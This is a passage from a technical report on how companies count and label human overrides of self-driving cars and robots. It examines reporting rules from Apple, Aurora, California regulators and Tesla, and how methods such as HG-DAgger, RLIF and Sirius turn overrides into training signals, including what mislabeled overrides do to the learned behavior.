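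Missed overrides distort the rate even if every label is correct. Suppose the million miles contained 49 dangerous moments. The drivers stepped in at 39 and missed 10, which ended in collisions. If tired drivers step in at 25 and miss 24, the rate of necessary overrides improves from one every 25,600 miles to one every 40,000, while collisions more than double.

If the count includes both actual and simulated contacts, a dangerous moment that the driver misses stays in the total, because it is counted as an actual contact instead of a simulated one. Schwall and colleagues published both kinds of contact together for Waymo's Phoenix driving.

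### Apple's change of rule

Apple's first disengagement report to California included a very large change in the rate. In a letter sent with the report in December 2018, Apple gave figures for April 2017 to June 2018 of 40,198 takeovers by drivers and 36,359 disengagements by the software, according to AppleInsider. That is 76,557 in 24,604 miles, or about three per mile. Apple told its drivers to take over whenever the car met something beyond its proven abilities, such as a construction zone, and the software handed back control whenever it detected an error.

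From July 2018, Apple reported only "Important Disengagements", those that might have led to a safety-related event or a traffic violation. It reported 28 in 56,135 miles, or one every 2,005 miles. The reported rate fell by a factor of about 6,200.

To separate the new rule from any improvement, one would need to know how many disengagements in the first period were important by the later definition. Call that number $I$. The fall is then the product of two factors:

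$$\underbrace{\frac{76{,}557}{I}}_{\text{relabeling}} \times \underbrace{\frac{I / 24{,}604}{28 / 56{,}135}}_{\text{improvement}} \approx 6{,}200.$$

If the cars had important disengagements at the same rate in both periods, about 12 of the 76,557 disengagements in the first period were important, and the new labeling rule explains the whole fall. If the rate was ten times as high in the first period, about 123 were important, and improvement explains a factor of 10 while the new rule explains a factor of about 620. Improvement could explain the whole fall only if all 76,557 were important, which is implausible because so many were routine.

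The "improvement" factor also includes any change in where the cars drove. Apple's monthly mileage was more than six times as high in the second period, so the routes or the fleet may have changed too. Apple could have removed most of this uncertainty by counting important disengagements for the earlier months, or all disengagements for the later ones. Its letter mentions an attachment on how it identified disengagements, but the regulator didn't publish that attachment.

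MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019) compared the 2,005 miles with 1.1 miles per disengagement for the full data. The 1.1 miles averages over both rules, so it doesn't describe the cars under either one. MacRumors also noted that Apple would have ranked much better against other companies if they had used similar thresholds, but each company decided for itself what to report.

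In a letter to the California DMV the year before, Apple (2017) proposed a narrower rule that would count a disengagement only if an unexpected event or failure required the driver to take control "in order to prevent a crash or traffic violation". Companies would leave out discretionary takeovers, such as when a driver thinks another vehicle is approaching too quickly. Apple argued that subjective elements in the existing rule had led companies to report inconsistently and had confused the public.

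In the same letter, Apple asked the department to drop a proposed requirement to describe the incident that would have happened without the disengagement, because this "requires speculation about future events that have not occurred". That is true, but Apple's own definition requires the same speculation. Under its proposal, companies would still have made that judgment, but without having to give the explanation that lets outsiders check it.

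### Aurora's Autonomy Performance Indicator

Aurora, a self-driving truck company, used a measure that openly depends on such judgments. Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2024 Shareholder Letter* (2025) defines the Autonomy Performance Indicator as the percentage of miles on its planned commercial route, between Dallas and Houston, that meet one of three conditions:

- The truck needed no support from an operator on board or other help on site.
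- The truck drove itself with remote input.
- The truck received support, but Aurora concluded "through internal analysis including simulation" that it hadn't been required.

The third condition makes sense if the aim is to predict how the truck will perform with nobody on board. Suppose an operator takes over because they think a car on an entrance ramp might cut in, but a good simulation shows the truck slowing down in time. The truck would have completed the trip without an operator, so counting the takeover as a failure would understate its readiness. Not counting unneeded support against the truck also removes a reason for managers to discourage cautious takeovers.

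But the review can only raise the score. Aurora can reclassify a supported mile as a success, while a mile without support counts as a success even if the operator should have stepped in. The letter doesn't say what share of miles had no support and what share were counted as successes after review, so an outsider can't tell how much of the score depends on the review.

Wrong labels could have a large effect on *100% API loads*, the share of deliveries in which every mile counted as a success. In a hypothetical set of 100 deliveries, 50 have no support. In each of the other 50, the operator takes over once, and 12 of those takeovers are required. A perfect review gives a score of 88 percent. If the reviewers wrongly label six of the 12 required takeovers as unnecessary, the score rises to 94 percent. A company with 88 deliveries without support and 12 with required takeovers would also score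 88 percent, but its score would depend much less on its simulator.

Aurora reported a score of 79 percent for the fourth quarter of 2024. It blamed a software problem in the first two weeks and reported 88 percent for the rest of the quarter, close to the roughly 90 percent it expected at launch. If deliveries were spread evenly, the score for those two weeks was about 30 percent. Aurora was right to publish both figures, because readers can decide whether to leave out the bad weeks.

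Aurora's Autonomy Performance Indicator measures commercial readiness as well as driving. Aurora designed it to penalize on-site support because that would be the most expensive kind of support. A flat tire lowers the score even if the truck stops safely, while help from a remote employee doesn't. Aurora used a separate measure to track progress on its safety case, the structured argument that its trucks are acceptably safe. A rise in the indicator therefore doesn't by itself show that the trucks have become safer.

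### The end of California's disengagement reports

California has required annual disengagement reports since 2014. In 2019, the California DMV said that the reports were "not intended to compare one company with another", but journalists and companies kept using them for such comparisons.

The reports also covered only driving under testing permits. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. The disengagement figures excluded any of those miles that Waymo drove under its deployment permit, which covers commercial service.

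The California DMV at first proposed monthly reporting of disengagements, according to Mondaq's *Californian Autonomous Vehicles Get a Revised Regulatory Load*. Companies objected that drivers often disengage for discretionary or routine reasons, and that this requirement had the least direct connection with safety of all the proposed measures. The DMV agreed and removed it, concluding that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The new rules became final on April 28, 2026.

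Local agencies had mixed views on replacing disengagement rates. In *San Francisco County Transportation Authority Feedback on Proposed Regulations* (2025), SFCTA asked the state to keep them alongside rates of collisions, injuries, deaths and immobilized vehicles. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency, or SFMTA (2025), didn't necessarily oppose replacing disengagement rates, but thought the main replacement might be "even more problematic".

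The companies' objection was reasonable, because in the example with 1,000 overrides, doubling the number of cautious takeovers doubles the raw count even if the software stays the same. But that is also a reason to publish more about each takeover, and the state chose instead to stop collecting reports of the precautionary ones.

It also left a gap between the old figures and the new. The last disengagement reports end on November 30, 2025, and companies had 120 days after the new rules took effect to start filing the replacement reports. As with Apple, no published period has counts under both sets of rules, so nobody can convert one series into the other.

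### What the new reports leave to judgment

Three new reports replace the old one, along with monthly mileage:

| Report | What triggers it | Which driving it covers |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A human driver takes over in response to a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably | Testing with a driver, and commercial cars that still need one |
| Immobilization | A car stops in an active travel lane and can't continue, so someone must retrieve it or drive it, on site or remotely | Driverless testing and commercial service |
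| Hard braking | The car brakes harder than 5 m/s² for at least 0.5 seconds and slows by at least 3 m/s, on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 mph | Testing, with or without a driver |

California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* has nine categories for the cause of a failure but no field for what would have happened without the takeover.

But a company still has to decide what counts as a malfunction, and SFMTA considers the definition "entirely subjective". One of the nine causes is the actions of other road users, which makes it harder to tell a malfunction from a difficult situation.

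The California DMV's definition also refers to driving reliably "on a sustained basis", so applying it can again depend on what would have happened without the override. If a camera fails for half a second and the driver takes over immediately, someone has to judge whether the car could have kept driving reliably.

Immobilizations are easier to observe, since a stopped car is visible and the company must report how many minutes it stood before a person drove it. It is harder to judge whether the car "cannot continue". If a remote driver moves a car after two minutes, it might have moved by itself after three. If everyone waits and the car eventually drives off, the stop may not count, however long it blocked the street. SFMTA warned that companies could leave out long waits for remote help on these grounds, and objected that "active travel lane" was vague.

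A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025 shows how much this could matter. Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, according to the California State Assembly, which also says the cars eventually completed their trips. Under the new definition, the number of immobilizations that day would depend on how many of the cars a person had to drive or retrieve.

A company can report hard braking without judging it, because a computer can apply the thresholds. Readers of the report then have to judge whether the driving was good. As SFMTA points out, a hard stop can be an excellent response to something unforeseeable or the result of driving too fast toward an obvious hazard.

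Companies must report the type of object that triggered the braking, its distance and how fast the car was closing in on it. A car approaching an object 20 meters away at 10 m/s, for example, would reach it in about two seconds. These figures show how urgent the situation was, but not whether the car should have slowed down earlier. The California DMV proposed that companies applying to change a driverless testing permit also describe what contributed to each event, but dropped the proposal because collecting this would take too much manual work.

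Some dangerous behavior will stay below the thresholds. In the earlier braking example, the software stops at 3 m/s², which is too gentle to count even though the car behind may hit it. Apart from freeways, San Francisco has almost no roads that meet the 35 mph speed-limit threshold, so SFMTA expected few or no braking reports from the city where most of the state's automated driving had occurred. The department reasoned that unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision on faster roads, and that a wider rule would collect many harmless maneuvers. But pedestrians and cyclists face most of their danger on slower streets.

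Overrides affect this measure too, because it counts only braking in autonomous mode. If a driver takes over before the software brakes, there is no event to report. Cautious drivers, who make a company's disengagement record look worse, therefore make its braking record look better.

### Tesla's remote operators

Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*, reports that all five takeovers by remote operators in federal crash data ended in a collision. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of Tesla, argues that these takeovers cast doubt on the company's claim to Level 4 autonomy, which means that the cars need no human to take over in the conditions they are designed for.

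The five collisions are worth investigating, but they can't give a crash rate for remote takeovers. The data include a takeover only if there was a crash to report, so the collision rate in the data will always be 100 percent. The data would look the same whether Tesla's operators took over five times and every takeover ended in a crash, or took over 5,000 times and one in 1,000 did. They also don't show whether the cars would have crashed if the operators had left them alone.

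In July 2026, Tesla's AI chief said that the company's robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised without a "notable" incident, according to *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026). That count depends on what Tesla considers notable, just as Apple's 28 depended on what counted as important. Even if a strict definition also gave zero incidents, the true rate could be as high as one every 127,000 miles, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

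James (2026) reports in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* that the total had passed one million miles by early September. Mileage alone doesn't settle the dispute, because to judge how much the cars depend on people, outsiders would need the number of all remote takeovers, including those that ended without a crash, and the miles over which they happened.

### What a published rate should disclose

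A reader can check a rate of necessary overrides only if the company publishes the numbers behind it. At a minimum, these are:

- all overrides, and separately all handovers by the system, before anyone decides which were necessary
- the miles driven over the same period, by place and type of road
- the labeling rule and the date of any change, with at least one period counted under both the old and new rules
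- the number of overrides labeled necessary, unnecessary and undetermined, and the number of flagged ones that reviewers later cleared
- the estimated sensitivity and specificity of the labels, and the size of the reference sample
- collisions in which nobody stepped in
- changes in the software or in the instructions to drivers.

Calculating a collision rate requires collisions and mileage from the same period. SFCTA noticed that the state's draft asked permit applicants for twelve months of collisions but a single mileage total with no time limit, so nobody could have calculated the rate.

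A company's override rate can change simply because it drives in different places. Suppose a car needs an override every 10,000 miles in a city and every 100,000 miles on freeways. If the company moves from 80 percent city driving to 20 percent, its average improves from one override every 12,200 miles to one every 35,700 with the same software. In June 2025, SFMTA (2025) asked for the location of every reportable event and for mileage by county and large city. The state now collects mileage every month, but it didn't adopt the breakdown by place.

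Rates based on small counts should be reported with a range. Even if every label was right, Apple's 28 important disengagements are consistent with a true rate between one every 1,400 miles and one every 3,000. The problem is worse for companies seeking permits. California lets companies with ordinary cars move from supervised to driverless testing after 50,000 miles, which SFCTA thought far too few. A car that needs an override every 25,600 miles on average would need about two in that distance, but would have about a one in seven chance of needing none.

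Companies may regard some of these details as trade secrets. SFCTA said companies in other transport services had abused trade-secret claims, and it wanted a public process for challenging them. An outside auditor could also check the recordings and the simulator in confidence, while the company publishes the counts and error rates.

In the million-mile example, the company could report 1,000 overrides, of which the replay flagged 60. It could also report the reference sample's estimate that about 40 were necessary, with a range of 32 to 65. That gives one necessary override every 25,000 miles, with a range of 15,400 to 31,300. Next to this rate, the company would list the ten collisions in which nobody stepped in.

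## How overrides are turned into training data

A company can train software on its overrides without first labeling which were necessary, although it needs those labels to publish how many were. The training method assumes the labels instead. Researchers take four kinds of training signal from an override, and each treats some of the recorded steps as good or bad before anyone has reviewed them.

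A robot's policy chooses a new movement several times a second. Developers can train it by imitation, which means adjusting it until its movements resemble recorded human ones. Or they can use reinforcement learning, in which they attach a number called a *reward* to each step and an algorithm adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as it can over the whole task. A value function, which earlier gave the chance of success, here estimates the reward still to come from a situation $s_t$:

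$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots\right].$$

The discount $\gamma$ is usually slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. A penalty at one step also lowers the value of the situations that usually lead to it, so the robot can learn to avoid them.

Suppose a robot arm is putting a peg into a hole and chooses one movement at each step, with seven steps a second. At step 31 the peg starts to tilt. The operator takes over at step 41, straightens the peg and gives back control after step 55. The robot finishes inserting the peg at step 70.

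### Copying what the human did

In HG-DAgger, the robot learns to imitate the human's actions during the takeover. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, used the method to teach a car to weave between parked cars. The car drove itself until the expert judged that it had left the set of safe situations, and the expert then steered it back. Apart from an initial set of demonstrations, only the expert's actions during these recoveries went into the training data. A common form of the learning rule is

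$$\max_\theta \sum_{t \,:\, \text{human in control}} \log \pi_\theta(a_t^H \mid s_t),$$

where $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ chooses action $a$ in situation $s$, and $a_t^H$ is what the human did. Training makes the human's action as likely as possible wherever the human took one.

The peg takeover adds 15 training examples, steps 41 to 55, and the other 55 steps go unused. Using these steps as examples implicitly labels the operator's actions as good. If the operator knocks the peg against the rim while straightening it, the robot learns to do that too. Whether the takeover was necessary matters much less, because a good correction is a good example even if the robot would have recovered by itself.

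Kelly and colleagues also use the timing of takeovers. Their policy consists of several neural networks, and they treat disagreement among them as a sign of risk. They recorded the disagreement at each takeover and averaged the last quarter of the readings to set a limit for safe operation. An expert who reacts late would probably push that limit too high. Kelly and colleagues warn that their method, HG-DAgger, doesn't suit tasks where the expert can't quickly recognize danger and react.

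A robot trained this way learns to recover from trouble but doesn't necessarily learn to avoid it. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) point out in *Expert Intervention Learning* that a policy could copy every recovery perfectly and still need rescuing constantly. The 15 examples show how to straighten a tilted peg, but not how to keep it from tilting.

### Penalizing the moment of takeover

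Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, start from the observation that it is often easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. They give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment, when it should learn to avoid getting into that position. Their method, RLIF, therefore uses only the fact that the human took over:

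$$r_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the human takes over at step } t+1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the peg example, step 40 gets −1 and the other 69 steps get 0. The value function spreads the penalty to earlier steps. If every run went like this one, with $\gamma = 0.97$, the value would be −0.74 at step 30 and −0.30 at step 1. But the robot passes through positions like the one at step 1 in every run, and the runs with no takeover pull the value there toward zero. A tilted peg leads to a takeover nearly every time, so after enough runs, most of the penalty should fall on the tilt.

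RLIF doesn't have to assume that the human acted well, because it doesn't reward the policy for matching the human. The human's steps go into the data with a reward of 0, like most of the robot's, and the robot can find a better way of avoiding takeovers. But it does depend on people taking over when the robot is doing badly and leaving it alone otherwise. If they step in for other reasons, the method penalizes the wrong behavior.

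Luo and colleagues tested this with simulated humans. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. The simulated human took over with a probability of

$$\begin{cases} 0.95 & \text{if } Q(s, a^H) > Q(s, a^R) + \delta \\ 0.05 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $a^H$ is the human's action, $a^R$ is the robot's, and $\delta$ is how much worse the robot's action must be before the human objects. In one task, a robot hand had to rotate a pen, and the simulated human could do this only about 10 percent as well as a reference expert. RLIF still reached a score of 64 out of 100, compared with 29 for HG-DAgger. When the takeovers came at random moments, RLIF scored only 28. Random timing did less damage in a task with a hopping robot, where the average score fell from 109 to 91.

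These simulated humans could judge actions much better than they could perform them, which is the situation RLIF suits best. Luo and colleagues also derive a limit on how far the trained policy can fall short of the best possible one:

$$\text{shortfall} \le \min\left(V^* - V^{\text{judge}},\; V^* - V^{\text{human}}\right) + \frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $V^*$ is the value of the best policy, $V^{\text{human}}$ that of the human's own way of acting, and $V^{\text{judge}}$ that of the policy the human has in mind when judging the robot. The quantity $\epsilon$ measures how often the trained policy's choices differ from those of the human's two policies. For methods that copy the human, the corresponding limit contains only $V^* - V^{\text{human}}$, so any value lost to clumsy corrections is added in full to that limit. The RLIF limit holds only if takeovers follow the rule above.

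With a person supervising a physical robot arm, RLIF learned in about 20 minutes to insert a tightly fitting peg with a 100 percent success rate. This suggests that at least one operator timed their overrides well enough for that task.

A reward of 0 also means that not intervening counts as approval. If the operator never takes over from a robot that stands still, the robot gets the same reward for standing still as for inserting the peg.

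### Marking the steps before the takeover

People need time to react, so the robot's mistake often comes well before the operator takes over. In the example, the peg has been tilting for ten steps, or about 1.4 seconds, by the time of the takeover. Two methods therefore mark a whole stretch of steps before the takeover.

Expert Intervention Learning gives each action a cost $Q(s,a)$, and the robot chooses the action with the lowest cost. (Luo and colleagues use $Q$ for a value, where higher is better.) Spencer and colleagues sort the recorded steps into three classes and set a condition for each:

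- The robot's steps well before a takeover, or in a run without one, are good enough: $Q(s,a) \le B$.
- The robot's last steps before a takeover are bad: $Q(s,a) > B$.
- The human's actions are the ones to copy: $Q(s,a^H) < Q(s,a')$ for every other action $a'$.

The threshold $B$ can be any fixed number, and the paper uses zero. Training adjusts the costs to reduce violations of these conditions, with larger violations counting for more. For example, a good-enough step adds $\max(0, Q(s,a) - B)$ to the total that training minimizes.

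Spencer and colleagues labeled the last 15 steps before the takeover as bad. In the peg example, those are steps 26 to 40, which include five steps from before the tilt. If the operator had taken three seconds to react, the takeover would have come at step 52 and the bad labels would have started at step 37, so the first six steps of the tilt would have counted as good enough.

Spencer and colleagues compared Expert Intervention Learning with HG-DAgger on a one-tenth-scale car that had to learn a right turn. The car stopped colliding after 223 steps of human control with HG-DAgger and after 311 with Expert Intervention Learning, but it steered about 38 percent less jerkily when trained with Expert Intervention Learning. They explain that HG-DAgger learned mostly from recoveries, which are jerky, while their method also learned from the smooth driving that nobody interrupted.

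Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, use similar classes in a method called Sirius, but only to decide how much each step counts when the robot copies it:

$$\max_\theta \sum_t w_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t), \qquad w_t = \frac{\text{desired share of the step's class}}{\text{actual share of the step's class}}.$$

Human corrections get 50 percent of the total training weight, and the 15 steps before a takeover get none. The initial demonstrations get a share equal to their share of the data, and the robot's other steps get the rest. Each step's weight is its category's share of the total weight divided by that category's share of the data. Suppose the data contain 30 percent demonstrations, 10 percent corrections, 10 percent steps just before takeovers and 50 percent other robot steps. Each correction then has a weight of $0.5/0.1 = 5$, and each of the other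 robot steps has a weight of $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$.

Sirius ignores the steps before a takeover, while Expert Intervention Learning teaches the robot to avoid them. Liu and colleagues also tried turning the classes into rewards, with +0.25 for corrections and −0.25 for the steps before them, but the reinforcement learning algorithm they used did worse than weighted copying. They suggest it had trouble learning values because human help made every recorded run end in success.

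Both teams chose 15 steps, but for different reasons. Liu and colleagues observed that their operator took about two seconds, or roughly 15 robot actions, to react. The car in the other experiment planned 15 steps ahead, so it had usually been heading for a bad position for that long. A company with different robots or slower operators would have to choose its own number.

Both methods assume that the human acted well and that the robot's mistakes fall within the marked stretch. They also treat the absence of an override as approval, so a mistake the operator misses goes into the data as acceptable behavior. For example, if the operator is looking at a phone while the robot scrapes the peg along the table, Sirius trains the robot to repeat the scraping.

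### A penalty that fades

Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, combine copying with a penalty that is largest just before the takeover and shrinks going backward. If $t$ is the robot's last step before the takeover, the reward becomes

$$\tilde r_{t-i} = r_{t-i} - 0.05 \times 0.6^i \qquad \text{for } i = 0, 1, 2.$$

In the peg example, the penalty is 0.05 at step 40, 0.03 at step 39 and 0.018 at step 38. It shrinks because it is less certain that earlier steps contributed to the takeover. These three steps cover less than half a second, so the value function has to propagate the penalty back to where the tilt began.

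The penalties are small compared with the rewards for the outcome (+10 for success and −2 for failure). Only the first two takeovers in each attempt carry a penalty, so an attempt with many takeovers can still earn a high total if it succeeds. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving*, penalized takeovers much more heavily. In their driving simulations, a takeover carried a 10-point penalty, the same as a collision. They applied it to the first step under human control, which the car also learns to copy, because they wanted the car to avoid the situation but imitate the human's response. They explicitly assume that people intervene only when the software is behaving badly.

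Res-HIL leaves the original policy unchanged and trains a second one to add corrections to its movements. The second policy copies the human by learning the difference between what the human did at each step and what the original policy would have done. On an easy peg task, the full method reached 100 percent success in 8 minutes. It reached 92 percent in 30 minutes without the penalty and only 20 percent without the copying, so the quality of the human's actions mattered more than the penalty in this task.

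The operators had instructions to step in when the robot's motion was likely to cause failure, damage or a departure from the task that it couldn't recover from. These instructions come close to limiting overrides to necessary ones, but the training used every takeover without testing whether the robot would have recovered.

The methods mark the 70 steps of the peg example as follows:

| Method | Steps 1–25 (robot) | Steps 26–40 (robot) | Steps 41–55 (human) | Steps 56–70 (robot) |
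|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Unused | Unused | Good, copy | Unused |
| RLIF | 0 | Bad at step 40 (−1), otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expert Intervention Learning | Good enough | Bad | Good, copy | Good enough |
| Sirius | Acceptable, weight 0.4 | Ignored | Good, weight 5 | Acceptable, weight 0.4 |
| Res-HIL | No penalty | Bad at steps 38–40 (−0.018, −0.03, −0.05) | Good, copy | No penalty, +10 for success |

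Suppose the override was unnecessary because the robot would have straightened the peg itself a second later. HG-DAgger still gets 15 useful examples, and Sirius only loses 15 steps it could have used. The other three methods penalize behavior that would have worked.

### Robot and driving programs in 2025 and 2026

The company Physical Intelligence trained a robot model to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe how it learned from demonstrations, its own attempts and human corrections. Each step costs one point and a failed attempt costs many more, so before rescaling, the value in a successful attempt is minus the number of steps left. A trained value function then scores the robot's actions by their *advantage*, which is how much better things went than expected:

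$$A_t = (\text{rewards over the next } N \text{ steps}) + V(s_{t+N}) - V(s_t).$$

Suppose the value function predicts that 30 steps remain when the peg starts to tilt and that 45 remain ten steps later. The advantage is $-10 - 45 + 30 = -25$. Each action in the training data is labeled positive if its advantage is above a threshold for the task and negative otherwise. When the robot works, it is instructed to act as in the positive examples.

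This is a kind of hindsight review, but only of the robot's actions. Amin and colleagues marked every human correction as positive whatever happened next, which they call "reasonable if we assume that human experts always provide good corrective actions". They also concede that even expert operators can't guarantee consistent quality. Their method doesn't test whether a takeover was necessary. On the hardest tasks, it more than doubled the number completed per hour, but that result combines the effects of corrections and the robot's own practice, so it doesn't show that all the corrections were good.

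Other robot projects also accept corrections without reviewing them. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts the same method to humanoid robots for shops, and gives corrections a positive signal "regardless of estimated advantage". In UniIntervene++, a newer version of their automatic intervention system, Deng and colleagues put every human takeover directly into the buffer that holds the demonstrations. They kept this arrangement from HIL-SERL, an earlier method that relies much more on people. In their tests, HIL-SERL had an average human intervention rate of 54 percent, so unreviewed human actions can make up a large part of a robot's training data.

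*ARMADA* (2025), a system in which people supervise several robots at once, uses the intervention rate to measure progress. After two rounds of further training on data that included takeovers, the rate fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius. A better policy should lower the rate, but more patient operators would too.

Self-driving car companies disclose less about how they turn overrides into training data. Waymo reviews takeovers afterward by replaying them. Schwall and colleagues describe using these replays to find and test software changes, but do not describe using them to choose which human actions a model learns from.

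Since a software update in April 2026, Tesla has required drivers who take over from its Full Self-Driving system to give a reason, according to Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on ‘Full Self-Driving’*. They must choose "Preference", "Discomfort", "Navigation" or "Critical", or record a voice note. These categories could help a great deal, because if every takeover counted as a penalty, one by a driver who wanted a different lane would count against the software as much as one that prevented a crash. But some drivers told Electrek that they tap an option at random to clear the screen, and a double tap on the microphone button sends an empty note.

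Teslamagz's *V14.3.2 (2026.2.9.8)* lists an upgraded reinforcement learning stage in the same release and says the reasons drivers select help Tesla refine the system. Neither account explains whether Tesla treats a takeover as an example for the system to copy, a penalty or both, or whether anyone reviews it before training. Tesla does not appear to have disclosed this.

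## What wrong labels do to the trained system, and how to limit it

A training program that penalizes every override also penalizes safe behavior that the driver overrides unnecessarily. Suppose a self-driving car turning into a busy road can wait for a very large gap (timid), take an adequate one (assertive) or take one that is too small (risky). The reward for progress is 0.9, 1.0 or 1.1 respectively, whether or not the driver takes over, and each override subtracts 1. The safety driver overrides 2 percent of the timid turns and 20 percent of the assertive ones, always unnecessarily. The driver also overrides 30 percent of the risky turns, always with good reason.

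| Overrides that carry the penalty | Timid | Assertive | Risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | **0.88** | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| All necessary ones, 25% of unnecessary ones | 0.895 | **0.95** | 0.80 |
| 40% of necessary ones, 25% of unnecessary ones | 0.895 | 0.95 | **0.98** |

In the first row, training favors the timid turn, although the assertive turn is just as safe and faster. In the second, the company reviews overrides in hindsight and dismisses 75 percent of the unnecessary ones, and training favors the assertive turn. In the third, the company also dismisses 60 percent of the necessary overrides, and training favors the dangerous turn. If the company dismisses 75 percent of the unnecessary overrides, training favors the dangerous turn once it also dismisses more than half of the necessary ones.

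The company can't avoid the review by changing the size of the penalty. If every override carries the same penalty, the risky turn ranks first when the penalty is below about 0.71, the timid turn ranks first when it is higher, and the assertive turn never ranks first.

### Takeovers at the wrong time

Something like the first row happened in a driving simulator. Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *HAIM-DRL*, trained a car while an experienced driver supervised it with a steering wheel and pedals. Their usual penalty for a takeover depends on how far the driver's action departs from the car's:

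$$\text{penalty} = 1 - \cos(\text{angle between the car's action and the driver's}).$$

When Huang and colleagues used a constant penalty of 1 instead of the usual penalty, the car learned to stay where it started. It reached its destination in 2 percent of test runs, down from 85 percent. They suggest that the driver may have taken over at the wrong moments, which disrupted the car's learning. That is plausible, but they ran this variant only once. Their method also gives no reward for progress, so standing still may have been the easiest way to avoid the penalty.

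The usual penalty works as a crude label because it is zero when the driver does what the car was about to do. But it measures disagreement, not danger. If the car is driving straight ahead at half throttle, the penalty is about 0.07 when the driver holds the throttle and steers slightly to miss a cyclist, but 2 when the driver brakes hard for no reason.

Luo and colleagues tested badly judged takeovers more directly with RLIF, the method that penalizes the robot's last step before a takeover. Their simulated human used one program to judge when to step in and another to control the robot afterward, so they could weaken each separately. These are the scores for a two-legged walking robot, where 100 is the level of a good reference policy:

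| | Good judge | Mediocre judge | Poor judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong operator | 109 | 86 | 79 |
| Weak operator | 103 | 67 | 34 |

The weak operator could reach only about 20 percent of the reference score alone, but RLIF learned to walk well from that operator's takeovers when the judge was good. HG-DAgger, which copies the operator, scored 12 with the same operator. A poor judge did more damage than a weak operator, although the result for a strong operator with a poor judge varied widely between runs (standard deviation 50).

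When takeovers came at random, the walking robot ended up about as good as its operator, with scores of 107, 76 and 19 for operators rated at 110, 70 and 20. Steps under human control never carry a penalty, so RLIF probably tends to copy them when the penalties contain no information. A hopping robot was an exception, scoring 75 with an operator rated at 15.

Real supervisors are inconsistent about timing even when they watch the same event. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed two operators 100 videos of robot failures, five times each, and asked them to mark when they would step in. More than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second. For one operator, 13 percent differed by more than 3.3 seconds. At seven steps a second, as in the peg example, that is 23 steps, so a method that labels the 15 steps before a takeover as bad could miss the mistake completely.

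*Q-OIL* casts doubt on whether people react to single mistakes. Over its 24 training runs, the robot's last action before a takeover was hardly worse than its actions at other times, but its progress over the preceding steps had usually stalled or reversed. In separate data, a rule based on stalled progress predicted 61 percent of human interventions, compared with 45 percent for a rule based on bad actions. But only 17.5 percent of the stalled-progress rule's predictions were right, so much about the timing remains unexplained. The finding is also less surprising because the participants' task was to step in when the robot was failing or making too little progress.

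The human corrections were often poor. After one, the robot needed an estimated 3.2 times as many steps to finish as after the best available action. After an action from a prepared demonstration, it needed an estimated 1.9 times as many. Both estimates come from the study's learned value function, which rates the policy trained alongside it as perfect.

In another test, four people supervised six training methods on two simulated tasks, and RLIF failed to learn within 8,000 to 12,000 steps. The trial was short, but it suggests RLIF's results with simulated supervisors may not hold with ordinary people.

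### Planning for inconsistent penalties

If an action sometimes leads to a takeover and sometimes doesn't, an ordinary value function learns only the average result. Zhang and colleagues train theirs to estimate the whole range of results. While practicing, the robot considers several actions and picks the one with the best average over the lower part of its range. In their simulated tests, people decided when to intervene but trained policies supplied the corrections, so bad human corrections couldn't explain those results. In two tasks with real robot arms, people also made the corrections. The method's success rate was 22 percent higher than RLIF's.

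This caution could make a timid system more timid. In the turning example with a penalty on every override, the timid turn scores 0.08 higher than the assertive one. If the car compares only the worst 70 percent of results for each turn, the gap grows to 0.16. The robots in the experiment had a strong incentive not to be timid, because success earned 10 points and an override lost only 1. That incentive is much weaker for a car that earns only slightly more for a quicker turn.

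### Weighting and correcting the penalties

When a label is doubtful, a company can scale the penalty by the probability that the override was necessary, instead of choosing between yes and no. In the braking example, rollouts give a probability of 0.2, so the car receives 0.2 of the full penalty. As long as the probabilities are right for each kind of behavior, the penalties will be right on average.

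Probabilities that are right only on average across all overrides aren't enough. Suppose the car makes each of the three turns 1,000 times, and the company has only the poor review from the last row of the table. The review labels 175 overrides necessary, of which 120 were, so each of those gets a penalty of 0.69. It labels the other 345 unnecessary, but 180 of them were necessary, so each gets a penalty of 0.52. The risky turn still scores highest, at 0.92 against 0.89 for the other two, because an unnecessary override still gets most of the penalty. The company would need to estimate the probability separately for each turn, for example by including the size of the gap in the rollouts.

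Another remedy uses the error rates of the labels. In 2013, Nagarajan Natarajan and colleagues published a way to train a classifier on labels that are wrong at random but at known rates. They changed the *loss*, the quantity that training minimizes, so that the errors cancel on average. Applied to overrides, the same idea gives these penalties:

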